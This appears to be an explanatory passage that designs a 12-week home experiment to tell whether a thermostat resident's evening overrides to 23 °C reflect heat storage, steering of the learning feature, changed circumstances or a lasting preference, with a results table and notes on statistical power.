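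A test in a real home could start with the resident who left the setting at 19 °C in November but raised it to 23 °C almost every evening in December. The resident would agree in advance to the following plan, which would take 12 weeks from early January, plus a check the next November.

For the first 28 evenings, the thermostat makes two small changes in random order. It starts at 18.5 °C on half the evenings and at 19.5 °C on the other half. It also delays the nine o'clock drop until eleven on half the evenings at each starting temperature. It shows the plan on the screen at six and stores the resident's entries, but does not update the schedule until the four weeks are over.

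The next eight weeks test for steering, with learning on for two weeks, off for four and on for two. The thermostat starts every evening at 19 °C throughout, so the two conditions differ only in what happens to people's entries. Entries count towards a later schedule while learning is on, but the thermostat discards them while it is off, and the screen says so. The analysis compares weeks 2 and 8, when learning is on, with weeks 4 and 6, when it is off. It leaves out weeks 1, 3 and 7 to give old habits time to fade, and week 5 so that there are two weeks of each kind. Both pairs of weeks are centred on week 5, so the comparison cancels out a steady trend, such as gradually warmer weather.

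Each week during the 12 weeks, the resident sees a question on the screen about whether one randomly chosen override is for tonight, for a few weeks or from now on. The resident can add a reason. Every entry expires after 60 days, so by November the thermostat has no old entries left and starts again at 19 °C.

| Test | Informative result | What it would suggest | What it could not separate |
|---|---|---|---|
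| Delaying the nine o'clock drop | Entries fall from 23 to 21 °C on those evenings | The resident was storing heat | If entries stay at 23 °C, a lasting preference from a habit |
| Changing the starting temperature | Entries depend on where the evening starts | The entry is partly a reaction to the offer | A deliberate exaggeration from a misunderstanding of the heating |
| Turning learning off | Entries fall to 21 °C | The resident was steering | If entries stay at 23 °C, an honest request from a habit or disbelief that learning is off |
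| Asking directly | "For a few weeks, my mother is staying" | Circumstances have changed | An honest answer from a strategic one, or one person's wishes from the household's |
| Letting old data expire | The resident asks for 23 °C again in November | The change has lasted | A new preference from lasting new circumstances, or the thermostat's influence from other causes |

The first two tests differ in how likely they are to detect an effect. If entries normally vary with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the difference between the averages of two sets of 14 evenings has a standard error of about 0.4 °C, so a fall from 23 to 21 °C would be obvious. If the starting temperature changed entries by half a degree, the test for that effect would need about 126 evenings to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is longer than the winter.

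The tests can also affect each other. A resident who finds the weekly question annoying may stop overriding, which would look in the log as if they had become content with 19 °C. The thermostat could skip the question in randomly chosen weeks to check for this. Expiring data reduces the benefit of steering, because an exaggerated entry affects the schedule for at most 60 days. But it also makes people teach the thermostat again, and some will give up and accept whatever temperature it sets.

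The thermostat can reasonably adopt 23 °C if the resident chooses it with or without the early drop, chooses it when learning is off, says the choice is meant to last, and asks for it again in November. That conclusion applies only to this household and this controller. If the manufacturer later changes how the thermostat learns, the manufacturer should repeat the test with learning off, because the resident may have a new reason to exaggerate.
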